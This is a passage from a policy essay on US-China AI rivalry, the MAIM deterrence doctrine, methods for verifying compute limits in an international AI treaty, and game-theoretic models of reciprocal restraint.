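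American hackers might learn what the chips were for by entering the cloud operator's network. But Chinese engineers who found them there could not easily tell whether they had come to observe, steal trade secrets or prepare sabotage, because the same access allows all three. A Chinese explanation would not help much either. Arnold notes that a state fearing sabotage has a rational motive to understate its progress, so American officials would have reason to doubt even an honest account.

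His case against MAIM is therefore strongest on indicators and espionage. Inspections could ease both problems, but only if China agreed to them before alarm in Washington led to a plan of attack.

### When a suspicion justifies an attack

In Arnold's account, a frightened government can wait for better information or attack at once. A simple calculation shows how its choice depends on what it fears. Let p be the probability that the rival is making a bid for dominance, L the loss if the bid succeeds, A the cost of attacking, including retaliation, and s the chance that an attack stops the bid. A government that weighs only these things will attack when

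p > A / (s × L)

With invented values of A = 10, L = 100 and s = 0.5, the threshold is 20 per cent. In the earlier example of a monitoring system, 28 per cent of alarms were real, so this government would attack at every alarm, and 72 per cent of its attacks would hit a state that had made no bid.

Follow-up inspections as accurate as those in the same example would prevent most of these mistakes. An alarm that the inspectors did not confirm would have only about an 8 per cent chance of being real. Over 1,000 six-month periods, the government would attack about 34 times instead of 132, and about five of those 34 attacks would be mistaken. But it would also let through about seven real bids that the inspectors failed to confirm.

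But inspections can reassure a government only if the loss it fears is limited. If L were 1,000, the threshold would fall to 2 per cent, and the government would attack even after inspectors had found nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the stakes as survival, which pushes L towards such values. A can be enormous too, because both countries have nuclear weapons. A government that feared nuclear retaliation might not attack even a real bid, and a rival that knew this would not be deterred. MIRI's condition of credibility requires a government to be willing enough to attack that its rival believes the threat, but a government that willing may also attack on a false alarm.

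One way out is to reduce the loss from coming second. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) evaluated MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government. Arnold recommends it for MAIM's problems other than observability. Mazarr and Mueller have since developed alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, partly to deter conflict and partly to avoid disrupting American progress.

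If resilience brought L down to 30 in the example, the threshold would rise to 67 per cent. An alarm alone would no longer justify an attack, though a confirmed one still would. States could then tolerate slower and less complete monitoring. But this approach depends on states being able to recover from a rival's lead. If superintelligence gave its owner permanent control, resilience would not help much.

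### What the authors of MAIM have argued since

Hendrycks and Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), repeating that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival, and that the policy question is which measures would make such threats less dangerous.

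This is a fair reply to anyone who hopes that sabotage will disappear if analysts reject the doctrine, since American officials might misread a chip stockpile whether or not they had heard of MAIM. But Arnold's objection still applies to what those officials perceive, and a misreading could lead to the same attack. The reply makes better observation more urgent but doesn't show that states can achieve it.

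In a November 2026 essay, Wang, a co-author of MAIM, warned that AI could accelerate nearly every field "at a pace beyond what humans can understand or monitor". If that includes AI research, he now shares some of Arnold's worry about speed. He proposed that the whole industry depart from its default path. Neither TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* nor ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports any mention of MAIM in the essay.

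In a follow-up post, Wang said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on all laboratories to devote the vast majority of their compute to customers and not to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. That resembles the line MAIM needs between acceptable use and destabilising projects. A rival could not rely on it without seeing how the chips were used, and even a company that kept its promise could have many chips left. If it had a million chips and kept 90 per cent for customers, the remaining 100,000 would be enough for the 35-day run described above.

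### Showing restraint and showing a target

Under deterrence, an inspection can both lower a rival's suspicion and improve its chances of a successful attack. Suppose China opened the disputed cloud service to American inspectors. They might confirm that the chips were serving banks and hospitals. They would also see how the cooling worked, where the power came in and how the network was connected, all of which a saboteur would want to know.

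Treaty inspections also risk exposing a state's projects to sabotage, but as an unwanted side effect. MAIM depends on that exposure, because its threat works only if each state's projects remain vulnerable to sabotage. A state that buried its data centres or concealed their layout might only want to protect them from a mistaken attack, but to its rival it would appear to be preparing a breakout.

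The attack threshold shows how the two effects interact. If A is again 10 but L is 200, and American planners put the chance of a successful attack without help from inside the site at 50 per cent, the threshold is 10 per cent. The inspectors find no sign of a bid, and the estimated chance of one falls to about 8 per cent, so the United States holds back. But if the visit has also raised the chance of a successful attack to 90 per cent, the threshold drops to under 6 per cent. The estimated chance of a bid is now above the threshold, so on this arithmetic the United States should attack.

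The numbers are invented, and no government would decide by formula, but a state deciding whether to admit inspectors would have to consider the possibility. The leading state has more reason to worry, because its projects are likely to come closest to what its rival regards as a bid for dominance. If inspectors reported only a verdict, as Hendrycks and colleagues imagine, the rival would become less suspicious without learning how to attack the site. Until that kind of inspection exists, the leading state could keep inspectors out, but its rival would keep watching through satellites and spies, and might take the refusal as evidence of a bid for dominance.

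## What can be observed: chips, data centres, training runs and models

A satellite can find a large data centre, but it cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To learn that, a rival needs records, sensors or people on the site. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, break the problem into four claims that a state would have to prove:

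- It has accurately described the work its declared chips did.
- That work obeyed the rules.
- Its known data centres did no other large job in secret.
- It has no hidden data centre, and no large stock of chips scattered over smaller sites.

A state that wanted to cheat would do so where its rival's monitoring was weakest. If monitoring had a 90 per cent chance of exposing a false declaration but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state would build a hidden data centre.

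Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle test all four claims. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think the human layers could offer some assurance soon, but that a determined state could probably get round the technical ones until engineers solve a long list of problems. They treat satellite images and 14 other methods as supplements. In November 2026 Shih and colleagues divided verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, and wrote that the available mechanisms still varied in maturity.

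### A draft treaty and its thresholds

How accurate the checks must be depends on what the treaty limits. A useful test case is MIRI's full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to report its plans, open its code and data to supervised inspection, use only approved methods and wait for written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed when the treaty took effect.

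These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1, and that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of 2025. The hypothetical run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP from earlier sections would use 120 times the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the threshold low partly because they expect better methods to produce more capable models with the same compute, and they call all their numbers best guesses.

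The draft would also require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of just under 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each state would file a register of its chips' locations, types and serial numbers within 120 days and update it every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and would keep broken ones on the register until inspectors had certified their destruction.

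The limit of 16 chips fits the training thresholds. On optimistic assumptions about speed, an unmonitored group of 16 H100s could reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins.

### How many chips an inventory can afford to miss

Compute accounting means comparing the work that a state's chips could have done with the work it has declared. The basic sum is:

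operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. For 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, the result is:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need only about 3,200 of those chips for the same 90 days. The table gives the numbers for other thresholds.

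| Size of hidden run | Chips needed for 90 days | Share of a stock of 100,000 | Share of a stock of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 32% | 3.2% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.32% | 0.032% |

If an inventory covers 96 per cent of a state's 100,000 chips, the missing 4,000 could finish a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in less than 90 days. A state with a million chips would need an inventory more than 99.6 per cent complete to rule out the same run in that time. Negotiators would therefore do better to set the permitted error as a number of chips than as a percentage. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. How long the chips go unnoticed also matters, since about 800 could finish the run in a year.

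The same problem arises inside known data centres. If inspectors can explain 95 per cent of what the 100,000 chips did over those 90 days, the unexplained 5 per cent amounts to about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than enough for a forbidden run. The speed of a chip is also open to dispute, because an H100 runs about twice as fast at lower numerical precision. To deal with this, MIRI's draft uses whichever of two counting methods gives the higher total.

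### Chip production and sales records

Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so the factory is a good place to start counting them. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory the chips need. Only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

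Observers would record chips as they left the production line and follow them through packaging, testing and assembly into servers. They would compare these records with manufacturers' and distributors' sales records and with buyers' declarations. If the records were complete, they would give an upper limit on the number of chips a state could own. The 1987 missile treaty provides a precedent, as it allowed inspectors to monitor the exits of certain factories for 13 years and to weigh vehicles and, in some cases, X-ray them. Chips are harder to identify from outside than missiles, although current AI chips can be distinguished by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices.

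Records from these companies miss chips that changed hands illegally. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. That range spans 900,000 chips, about 280 times as many as a 90-day training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs. As China makes more of its own chips, records from Nvidia and TSMC will also cover a smaller share of its stock. Taiwan would probably not sign as a state, so the draft suggests copying the arrangement under which it accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

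Sales records also reveal who is buying chips, perhaps including military and intelligence agencies, and how fast each customer is expanding. Inspectors could limit this disclosure by checking samples instead of whole ledgers. Companies already keep such records, so governments could begin comparing them fairly soon. Following every chip from factory to scrapyard would take longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI report, lists it among the projects that need an early start.

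### Inventories and location checks

An inventory begins with each owner declaring its chips. Inspectors visit the site, count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register and install cameras to show whether any leave. They could check a random sample of serial numbers rather than every chip. If a site had secretly sent away 3,200 of its 100,000 registered chips, checking 100 serial numbers chosen at random from the register would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one chip missing.

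Random checks work well against the diversion of registered chips, but they cannot find chips that were never registered. This makes existing chips a serious problem, because a treaty that tracked only new production would leave them all unregistered. Scher and colleagues doubt that voluntary declarations would solve this, since Washington and Beijing would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

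Owners might also prove a chip's rough location without letting inspectors in. Computers at known places would send the chip a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret digital key. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply received within 10 milliseconds of the message must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Several computers in different places could narrow the area. This method would reveal less than an inspection visit, but anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

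Inspectors could start counting chips now, but location checks secure enough to use against a rival state need more work. In 2024, Aarne and colleagues at CNAS estimated that chip security mechanisms this strong would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions could be ready in months. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and thought the work would still take the full two to five years. Owners of existing chips could also refuse to install the location-checking software.

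A full inventory of chips would give the rival a list of places to attack. But Baker and colleagues consider the inventory less sensitive than information about what the chips are doing, and they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

### Satellite images and electricity data

Analysts looking for an undeclared data centre would search satellite images for large buildings with substations, heavy power lines and unusual heat. They would estimate the site's electricity use, convert it into a number of chips and compare that number with the other state's declarations. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts and 3,200 need only a little over 2 megawatts, before counting cooling and other equipment.

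Scher and colleagues rate how useful different methods would be to a foreign government looking for groups of various sizes. These ratings are judgements, not detection rates measured in trials.

| H100s in the group | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target date for registration | Satellite images | Electricity data | Sales records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
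| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Some use | No use | Very useful |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | No use | No use | Very useful |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | No use | No use | Very useful |

For most group sizes, the target date roughly matches the time the group would need to break the ban, but the largest groups could break it within hours. The treaty text is more ambitious than this timetable, since it requires states to register every group above 16 chips within 120 days.

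Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 32,000 chips, which satellites would have a good chance of finding if they were all in one place. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP over the same period would take 3,200, which falls in the uncertain range. Satellites could therefore be much more useful for verifying a cap near the size of the largest runs than one as low as MIRI's.

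A state can also disguise a data centre as an industrial site or put it underground. Inspectors could visit aluminium smelters and other heavy users of electricity to check for hidden data centres, and construction might attract attention. But Baker and colleagues regard satellite images as a supplement because a careful state could evade them. More efficient chips would make evasion easier by doing the same work with less power, which is one reason the MIRI draft bans research into them.

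This kind of monitoring is already available and reveals almost nothing that a rival could not find out anyway. But Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell training from customers' work by power use alone if the operator were trying to deceive.

### Declared training runs and their logs

To check how a developer used its chips, a verifier needs the developer's own account of the work and a way to test it. The developer declares a training run in advance, including its code, data and expected compute. The verifier later picks at random one copy of the weights saved during training, repeats the next stretch of training from that copy and checks whether the result roughly matches the next saved copy.

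A match is evidence that the declared run produced the model. The verifier must also check that the site had no capacity left for a second run, by comparing the total declared work with the time and power the chips used. A hidden job might show up as declared work that took suspiciously long, or as more electricity than that work needed.

Repeating even a little of the training takes a lot of computing. To check 1 per cent of the hypothetical 35-day run on 100,000 chips, the verifier would need 1,000 similar chips for 35 days. These chips would have to be in a data centre that both governments trusted, because the verifier would be handling the developer's weights and code. Baker and colleagues list building such centres as an unsolved task. They also warn that a developer might forge records that pass the test without having done the declared training.

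Better sensors would reduce how much work could be hidden, but installing them would be expensive. Keeping errors reasonably small might require every chip to have its own sensor or a device that reads its communications. Nvidia alone was expected to ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024, so equipping every chip would mean making and fitting millions of devices. One sensor for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise. Devices that read all the traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of the surrounding hardware.

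Security features inside the chips could in theory produce the most exact record, because each chip would certify what it had run. But researchers working alone on small budgets have broken such protections several times, and some design flaws can't be fixed after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Research spending has been tiny by comparison; they mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for devices that would enforce rules from outside the chip, and an expected $2–10 million in 2025 for hardware methods.

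The details that make logs useful to a verifier also make them worth stealing. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, an essay on the Noahpinion blog, argues that companies can safely publish some information about training compute, data and model design, because leading companies in both countries probably already know the industry's general technical figures and publication would be unlikely to change the balance between them. This reasoning is plausible for summary figures, but it does not apply to the MIRI draft, which would give inspectors access to all the code and data for any monitored run.

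### Inspections

Scher and Thiergart observe that access can often substitute for technology. If no sensor can show reliably that chips are idle, an inspector can go to the data centre and check that they are switched off. Under the MIRI draft, if the treaty's technical body cannot confirm what a group of chips is doing, the operator must turn them off and let inspectors check that they stay off.

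At a working data centre, inspectors would count the chips, compare the building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms, and fit seals and cameras. They could also check the cables, because training a model across many chips requires the chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. An operator might therefore connect 128 chips closely to one another and limit the group's outside link to a speed that can carry text but is too slow for efficient training with other groups. Scher and Thiergart find this approach especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing equipment and inspectors would not have to read any code.

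Inspectors see only the places they visit, so they need satellites, sales records or informants to find undeclared sites. They also learn little from a short visit about what happened the week before, so the draft calls for continuous on-site monitoring. The draft would also require every monitored facility to be easy to reach, perhaps within 12 hours of an international airport.

Routine inspection is the most mature of the methods that require access. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. This precedent only partly applies to AI, because the agency mainly tracks physical material and an AI inspector must also find out what a machine is calculating.

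A military or intelligence agency is unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors into its data centres. The draft would allow monitoring of such sites to rely more on automated methods and less on visits. Scher and colleagues accept that other states might find this unfair. It would also mean that the sites with the fewest inspectors depend most on the technical methods that are least ready.

### Tests of the models

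Testing what a model can do addresses governments' worries more directly than counting chips. A verifier might want to know whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, or how much AI research it can do unaided. The two sides would first agree on the tests, then confirm that the developer had supplied the right model, run the tests on a computer both trusted, and release an agreed summary of the results.

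It is hard to confirm that a model submitted for testing is the right one. A developer could submit a weaker model than the one it uses internally, so the verifier would need to link the tested weights to a training run or to the model in daily use. Testing a public product over the internet is easier, but a dishonest operator might recognise the tester and send different answers. Neither kind of test can rule out the existence of models that the developer has not declared.

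A low score is a good result, but it supports only the claim that a model failed particular tests under particular conditions. Better instructions or further training might still bring out the ability being tested. Scher and Thiergart think the science of such tests is at an early stage, and warn that verifiers may be unable to check many important properties even if they solve the security problems.

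A test also reveals how capable the model is, which the developer may want to hide, and its questions may expose what the tester knows about weapons. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of the method to become available soon, but doubted that existing chips could protect the data against a well-resourced state.

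### Interviews and whistleblowers

Hundreds of people may work on a frontier model, and any of them could expose a lie. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, not including many of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

A whistleblower programme could let employees read some of the claims their company has made to the verifier. They would meet the verifier regularly in person and could report anything false, perhaps anonymously or for a reward. Interviews may also catch people who intend to keep the secret but contradict one another. Either method could expose a hidden data centre, a forged log or a banned experiment.

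The chance that an insider will reveal a violation depends on the size and loyalty of the group. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 94 per cent. With a team of 30, it would fall to 26 per cent. But a state would choose its most loyal staff and watch them closely, so the chances could be much lower. A secret project may also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the work.

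Scher and colleagues are more optimistic than Baker and colleagues about whistleblowers. They expect governments to sign a treaty like theirs only when fear of AI is widespread, and think some employees would then feel a duty to report violations. That argument is weaker for an agreement based mainly on strategic rivalry, because an employee might see reporting a violation as helping a foreign power. Their provision for interviews has a related weakness, because it lets the researcher's home government supervise the conversation to prevent misconduct, and few people would admit to a secret state project with an official in the room.

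Governments could set up these methods faster and more cheaply than new hardware. But employees know far more than a verifier needs, including training methods that a rival would want. Baker and colleagues would restrict the questions to a narrow list agreed in advance. Intelligence agencies can recruit informants without any agreement, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. Information obtained this way is harder for third parties to check, and the state being spied on will regard the collection as hostile.

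### Why compute is an imperfect measure of capability

Most of these methods count chips or operations, although governments care about what the finished model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly. They propose limiting compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, while chips are expensive physical objects that inspectors can count.

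Better training methods make any cap set in FLOP less effective over time, perhaps quickly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, the number of chips needed to match a 90-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP would fall from 3,200 to about 120, too few for satellites to help find. Even if nobody cheated, an inventory that was accurate enough when the treaty began would no longer be accurate enough.

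Progress is also uneven. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress in a single step. A similar discovery could make a threshold obsolete before negotiators could lower it.

The rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, applied to the training text, leaves out the computation used for reinforcement learning, while the MIRI draft includes reinforcement learning in its definition of training. Counting that computation in practice may be harder, because a model attempting practice tasks does much the same work as a model serving customers. Limits on the data links between groups of chips might not stop a model from attempting these tasks.

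A cap on training also leaves inference unlimited. Scher and colleagues accepted this gap because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research very far by themselves. They wrote that once a model could substantially automate such research, the rules would have to cover its use as well as its training, with more invasive controls. Verifying that nobody is training a new model is easier than verifying that an existing one is being used only for permitted work.

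Developers are also learning to spread training over many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could combine for a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small facilities. The MIRI draft tries to address this by treating chips in different places as one group if they work on the same task or have fast enough connections. Baker and colleagues likewise count scattered chips under one owner's control as a single cluster. These rules define what is illegal, but inspectors would still have to discover that the sites were working together. Tracking individual chips and talking to staff should work better for this than looking for large buildings.

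Scher and colleagues want their treaty to last for decades if necessary, so they would also ban research that makes training more efficient or easier to disperse. The ban would keep the threshold effective for longer, but verifiers would have to monitor researchers as well as machines. They propose interviews, checks on where former AI researchers work, and American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, while around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Monitoring even the smaller group would be intrusive, and a researcher can work on an algorithm without a large data centre.

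Baker and colleagues doubt that any verification system could enforce a fixed compute limit indefinitely, because chips are becoming faster and more numerous while algorithms improve. They would use verification to monitor the most capable models, so that governments could understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. They suggest that governments needing more time could restrict chip production or the largest algorithmic experiments, though at considerable cost.

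## How verified information can support reciprocal restraint

A complete inventory of chips would slow AI development only if the inspectors' findings gave each government a reason to hold back. Under reciprocal restraint, each side limits its own development because it can see that the other is doing the same, and only for as long as it can see that. If the United States discovered a forbidden Chinese training run, it would stop limiting its own development too.

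The United States and China do not have to trust each other to practice reciprocal restraint. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for American Progress, argues that both sides need only understand how dangerous it would be to lose control of frontier AI. It quotes Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He may mean that Chinese cooperation could change his mind, or that nothing would. Taken literally, the remark makes a US pause depend on a Chinese one, and verified information could show whether China had paused.

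*America First*, a Substack essay, discusses whether the United States could slow AI development on its own, since the case for coordination rests on the fear that China would otherwise overtake it. If China could not, the United States could slow down without Chinese promises, though it would still have to monitor Chinese progress. This is risky because the size of the American lead is uncertain. A follower four months behind could catch up in about four months if the leader stopped completely, but would need longer if the leader only slowed down.

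### When detection makes compliance worthwhile

The following payoffs are invented to illustrate the effect detection can have. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the United States and the second is the payoff to China.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two states promise not to race and both keep the promise, each gets a payoff of 3. A state that races in secret while the other keeps its promise gets 5, and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1. Without monitoring, racing is the better choice whatever the other state does, because 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Both states therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI race as one. The paper measures a state's security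 as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure while its rival continues.

Now let p be the chance that the other side detects cheating in time, and suppose that detection sends both states back to racing. Cheating is then worth, on average:

5 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 5 − 4p

Compliance is worth 3, so cheating has no advantage once p reaches 0.5. The monitoring system from the earlier example, with its 20 per cent chance of detection each month, had a 74 per cent chance of catching six months of cheating, which would make cheating worth only about 2. But it had a 49 per cent chance of catching three months of cheating, which leaves cheating worth very slightly more than 3. If the other side also needed a month to respond, the chance of detecting three months of cheating in time would fall to 36 per cent, and the value of cheating would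 rise to almost 3.6.

False alarms reduce the value of complying. If there were a 10 per cent chance that a false alarm would end the agreement while both sides were keeping it, compliance would be worth 2.8 and p would have to reach 0.55.

Detection also protects the state that keeps its word. Suppose the United States is deciding whether to sign and puts the chance that China will comply at q. Without monitoring, signing and complying has an expected payoff of 3q, which exceeds the payoff of 1 from an open race only if q is above one-third. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, a Chinese violation would do less harm to the United States, because half the time it could return to racing before it was too late. The threshold for q would then fall to one-fifth, so monitoring reduces how much the United States must trust China before signing.

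A real agreement would be harder to keep stable than this. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models governments that propose an agreement, join it, comply and later restart development, using values set in advance. It leaves out false findings. It also notes that investment during a treaty can change how long a follower needs to catch up. If China spent a two-year pause building chip factories, a return to racing might suit it better than the original race did. Its payoff from detected cheating would then be higher than 1, so the agreement would need a higher chance of detection.

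Other researchers doubt that the prisoner's dilemma is the right description. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states are informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. On those assumptions, they argue, a race could provoke a war or produce a system nobody can control, and even a controlled system could destroy democracy in the country that built it. States would then prefer mutual restraint to racing and would race only if they thought others would, a situation Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma.

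In the table, undetected cheating would then be worth less than 3, perhaps 2. Each state would want to hold back if it were more than 50 per cent confident that the other would, so inspectors would only have to reassure each state, not deter cheating. But this depends on both governments believing that winning is dangerous for the winner. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race or pause. Their best choice depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from an uncontrolled system and technological uncertainty.

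### A leader that prefers to race

Suppose the United States is well ahead and expects to win. Racing is now worth 4 to it and undetected cheating 9, while China's payoffs stay the same. For the leader, cheating is worth:

9 × (1 − p) + 4 × p = 9 − 5p

Even if detection were certain, the leader would get a payoff of 4 from breaking the agreement, more than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint. No monitoring system could make this leader comply, and it would have no reason to sign. Daley also argues that verification in general cannot create a mutual interest in restraint. Better inspections would only give China more accurate evidence that the United States was not holding back.

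The leader's payoffs could change if it came to see racing as more dangerous. If a serious accident cut the value of racing to 2 and the value of undetected cheating to 6, the leader would comply once the chance of detection reached 75 per cent. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) expects a similar shift, because mass unemployment, terrorism and rogue agents would cause turmoil whichever country's AI was responsible. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, similarly think that China's opposition to a slowdown may soften if its companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. In both cases, evidence about the technology would have to create an interest in restraint before evidence about compliance became useful.

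Different terms could also persuade the leader to agree. In the example, the two states together get 6 from mutual restraint and 5 from racing, so the follower could give the leader part of its share and both could still do better than by racing.

| Terms | Leader's payoff if both comply | Chance of detection that deters the leader | Follower's payoff if both comply | Chance of detection that deters the follower |
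|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3 | None is high enough | 3 | 50% |
| Leader gains 1.5, follower loses 1.5 | 4.5 | 90% | 1.5 | 88% |
| Leader gains 2, follower loses 1 | 5 | 80% | 2 | 75% |

Both states do better under either unequal bargain than by racing, but these bargains need much better monitoring. The follower especially needs to see a great deal, because its monitoring deters the leader. A concession that helps the leader more than it hurts the follower, as in the last row, is easier to enforce. However, if racing were worth 6 to the leader, the two states would get a total of 7 by racing, and no division of the 6 points available from restraint could satisfy both.

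### Four kinds of unequal bargain

An agreement could set unequal ceilings on training runs, such as 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the United States and 10²⁶ FLOP for China. The United States would keep an advantage, but China would know how large that advantage could become, at least in compute, which it could not know in an open race with no limits.

China would probably object to having its inferiority written into a treaty. The Center for American Progress cites a post by the state broadcaster CCTV, which many observers took as a list of Chinese conditions for the September talks. The post demanded that the United States first prove that any rules were "equally effective against its own companies". When American AI executives called for a slowdown in September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as fearmongering. Leicht and Singer attribute that response partly to China's opposition to American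 containment of its economy. The leader worries instead that a fivefold advantage in compute would not protect its lead if the follower's training methods became much more efficient than its own.

**Staged access.** The two sides could begin with steps that reveal little and move to more intrusive ones as each sees the other reciprocate. Center for American Progress proposed five opening steps:

- a hotline
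- an agreed definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
- a regular working group
- open publication of research on keeping AI systems under control
- a joint statement by the two presidents

Later steps could include chip counts and inspections. The United States would risk little at first and could stop if China did not respond, while China would gain a growing record of American behaviour and a route to better access.

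*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a leader that knows whether it would use a decisive advantage to violate the follower's sovereignty, while the follower does not. A gesture can reassure the follower only if a leader with bad intentions would be unwilling to make the same gesture. Any leader could publish safety research, so doing so would prove little, but one planning to dominate its rival would be much more reluctant to let permanent monitors into its largest data centres. If steps like monitoring come last, the follower might wait years for real reassurance while development continues.

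AI Frontiers proposes skipping the stages with a "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's frontier AI companies, with read-only access to messages, code and records of chip use. This would answer the follower's doubts much sooner, but the leader would have to reveal almost everything before seeing how the follower behaved.

The advance-notice agreement that Daley sketches would not cap development, so the United States, as the leader, could continue. It might accept if a rival's emergency effort to catch up could harm it more than concealment would help it, but not if it expected a lasting monopoly, because notice would give the rival time to respond that the United States hoped to deny it. The rival can object that it would learn about each American advance without being able to prevent it.

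The leader could also offer technology in exchange for restraint and inspection. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models a leader and a follower that accumulate discoveries. Any new discovery may be the breakthrough that ends the race, and research sometimes causes accidents that harm both sides. Under the bargain in the paper, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on.

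When the breakthrough is very valuable, the deal may work only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, it holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a gap of one, the follower would rather race, and with a gap of three or more, the leader is too confident of winning to share. Cash payments can fail where shared technology succeeds, because the gap grows while the follower waits. Eventually the leader can stop paying without fear of being overtaken, and a follower that foresees this will refuse the deal. Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the follower's threat to resume racing credible.

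Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can hold even when monitoring is poor. For some parameter values, the follower would not cheat even if the leader could not see its research at all, because secret research is expensive and an accident might expose it, which would end the supply of free technology.

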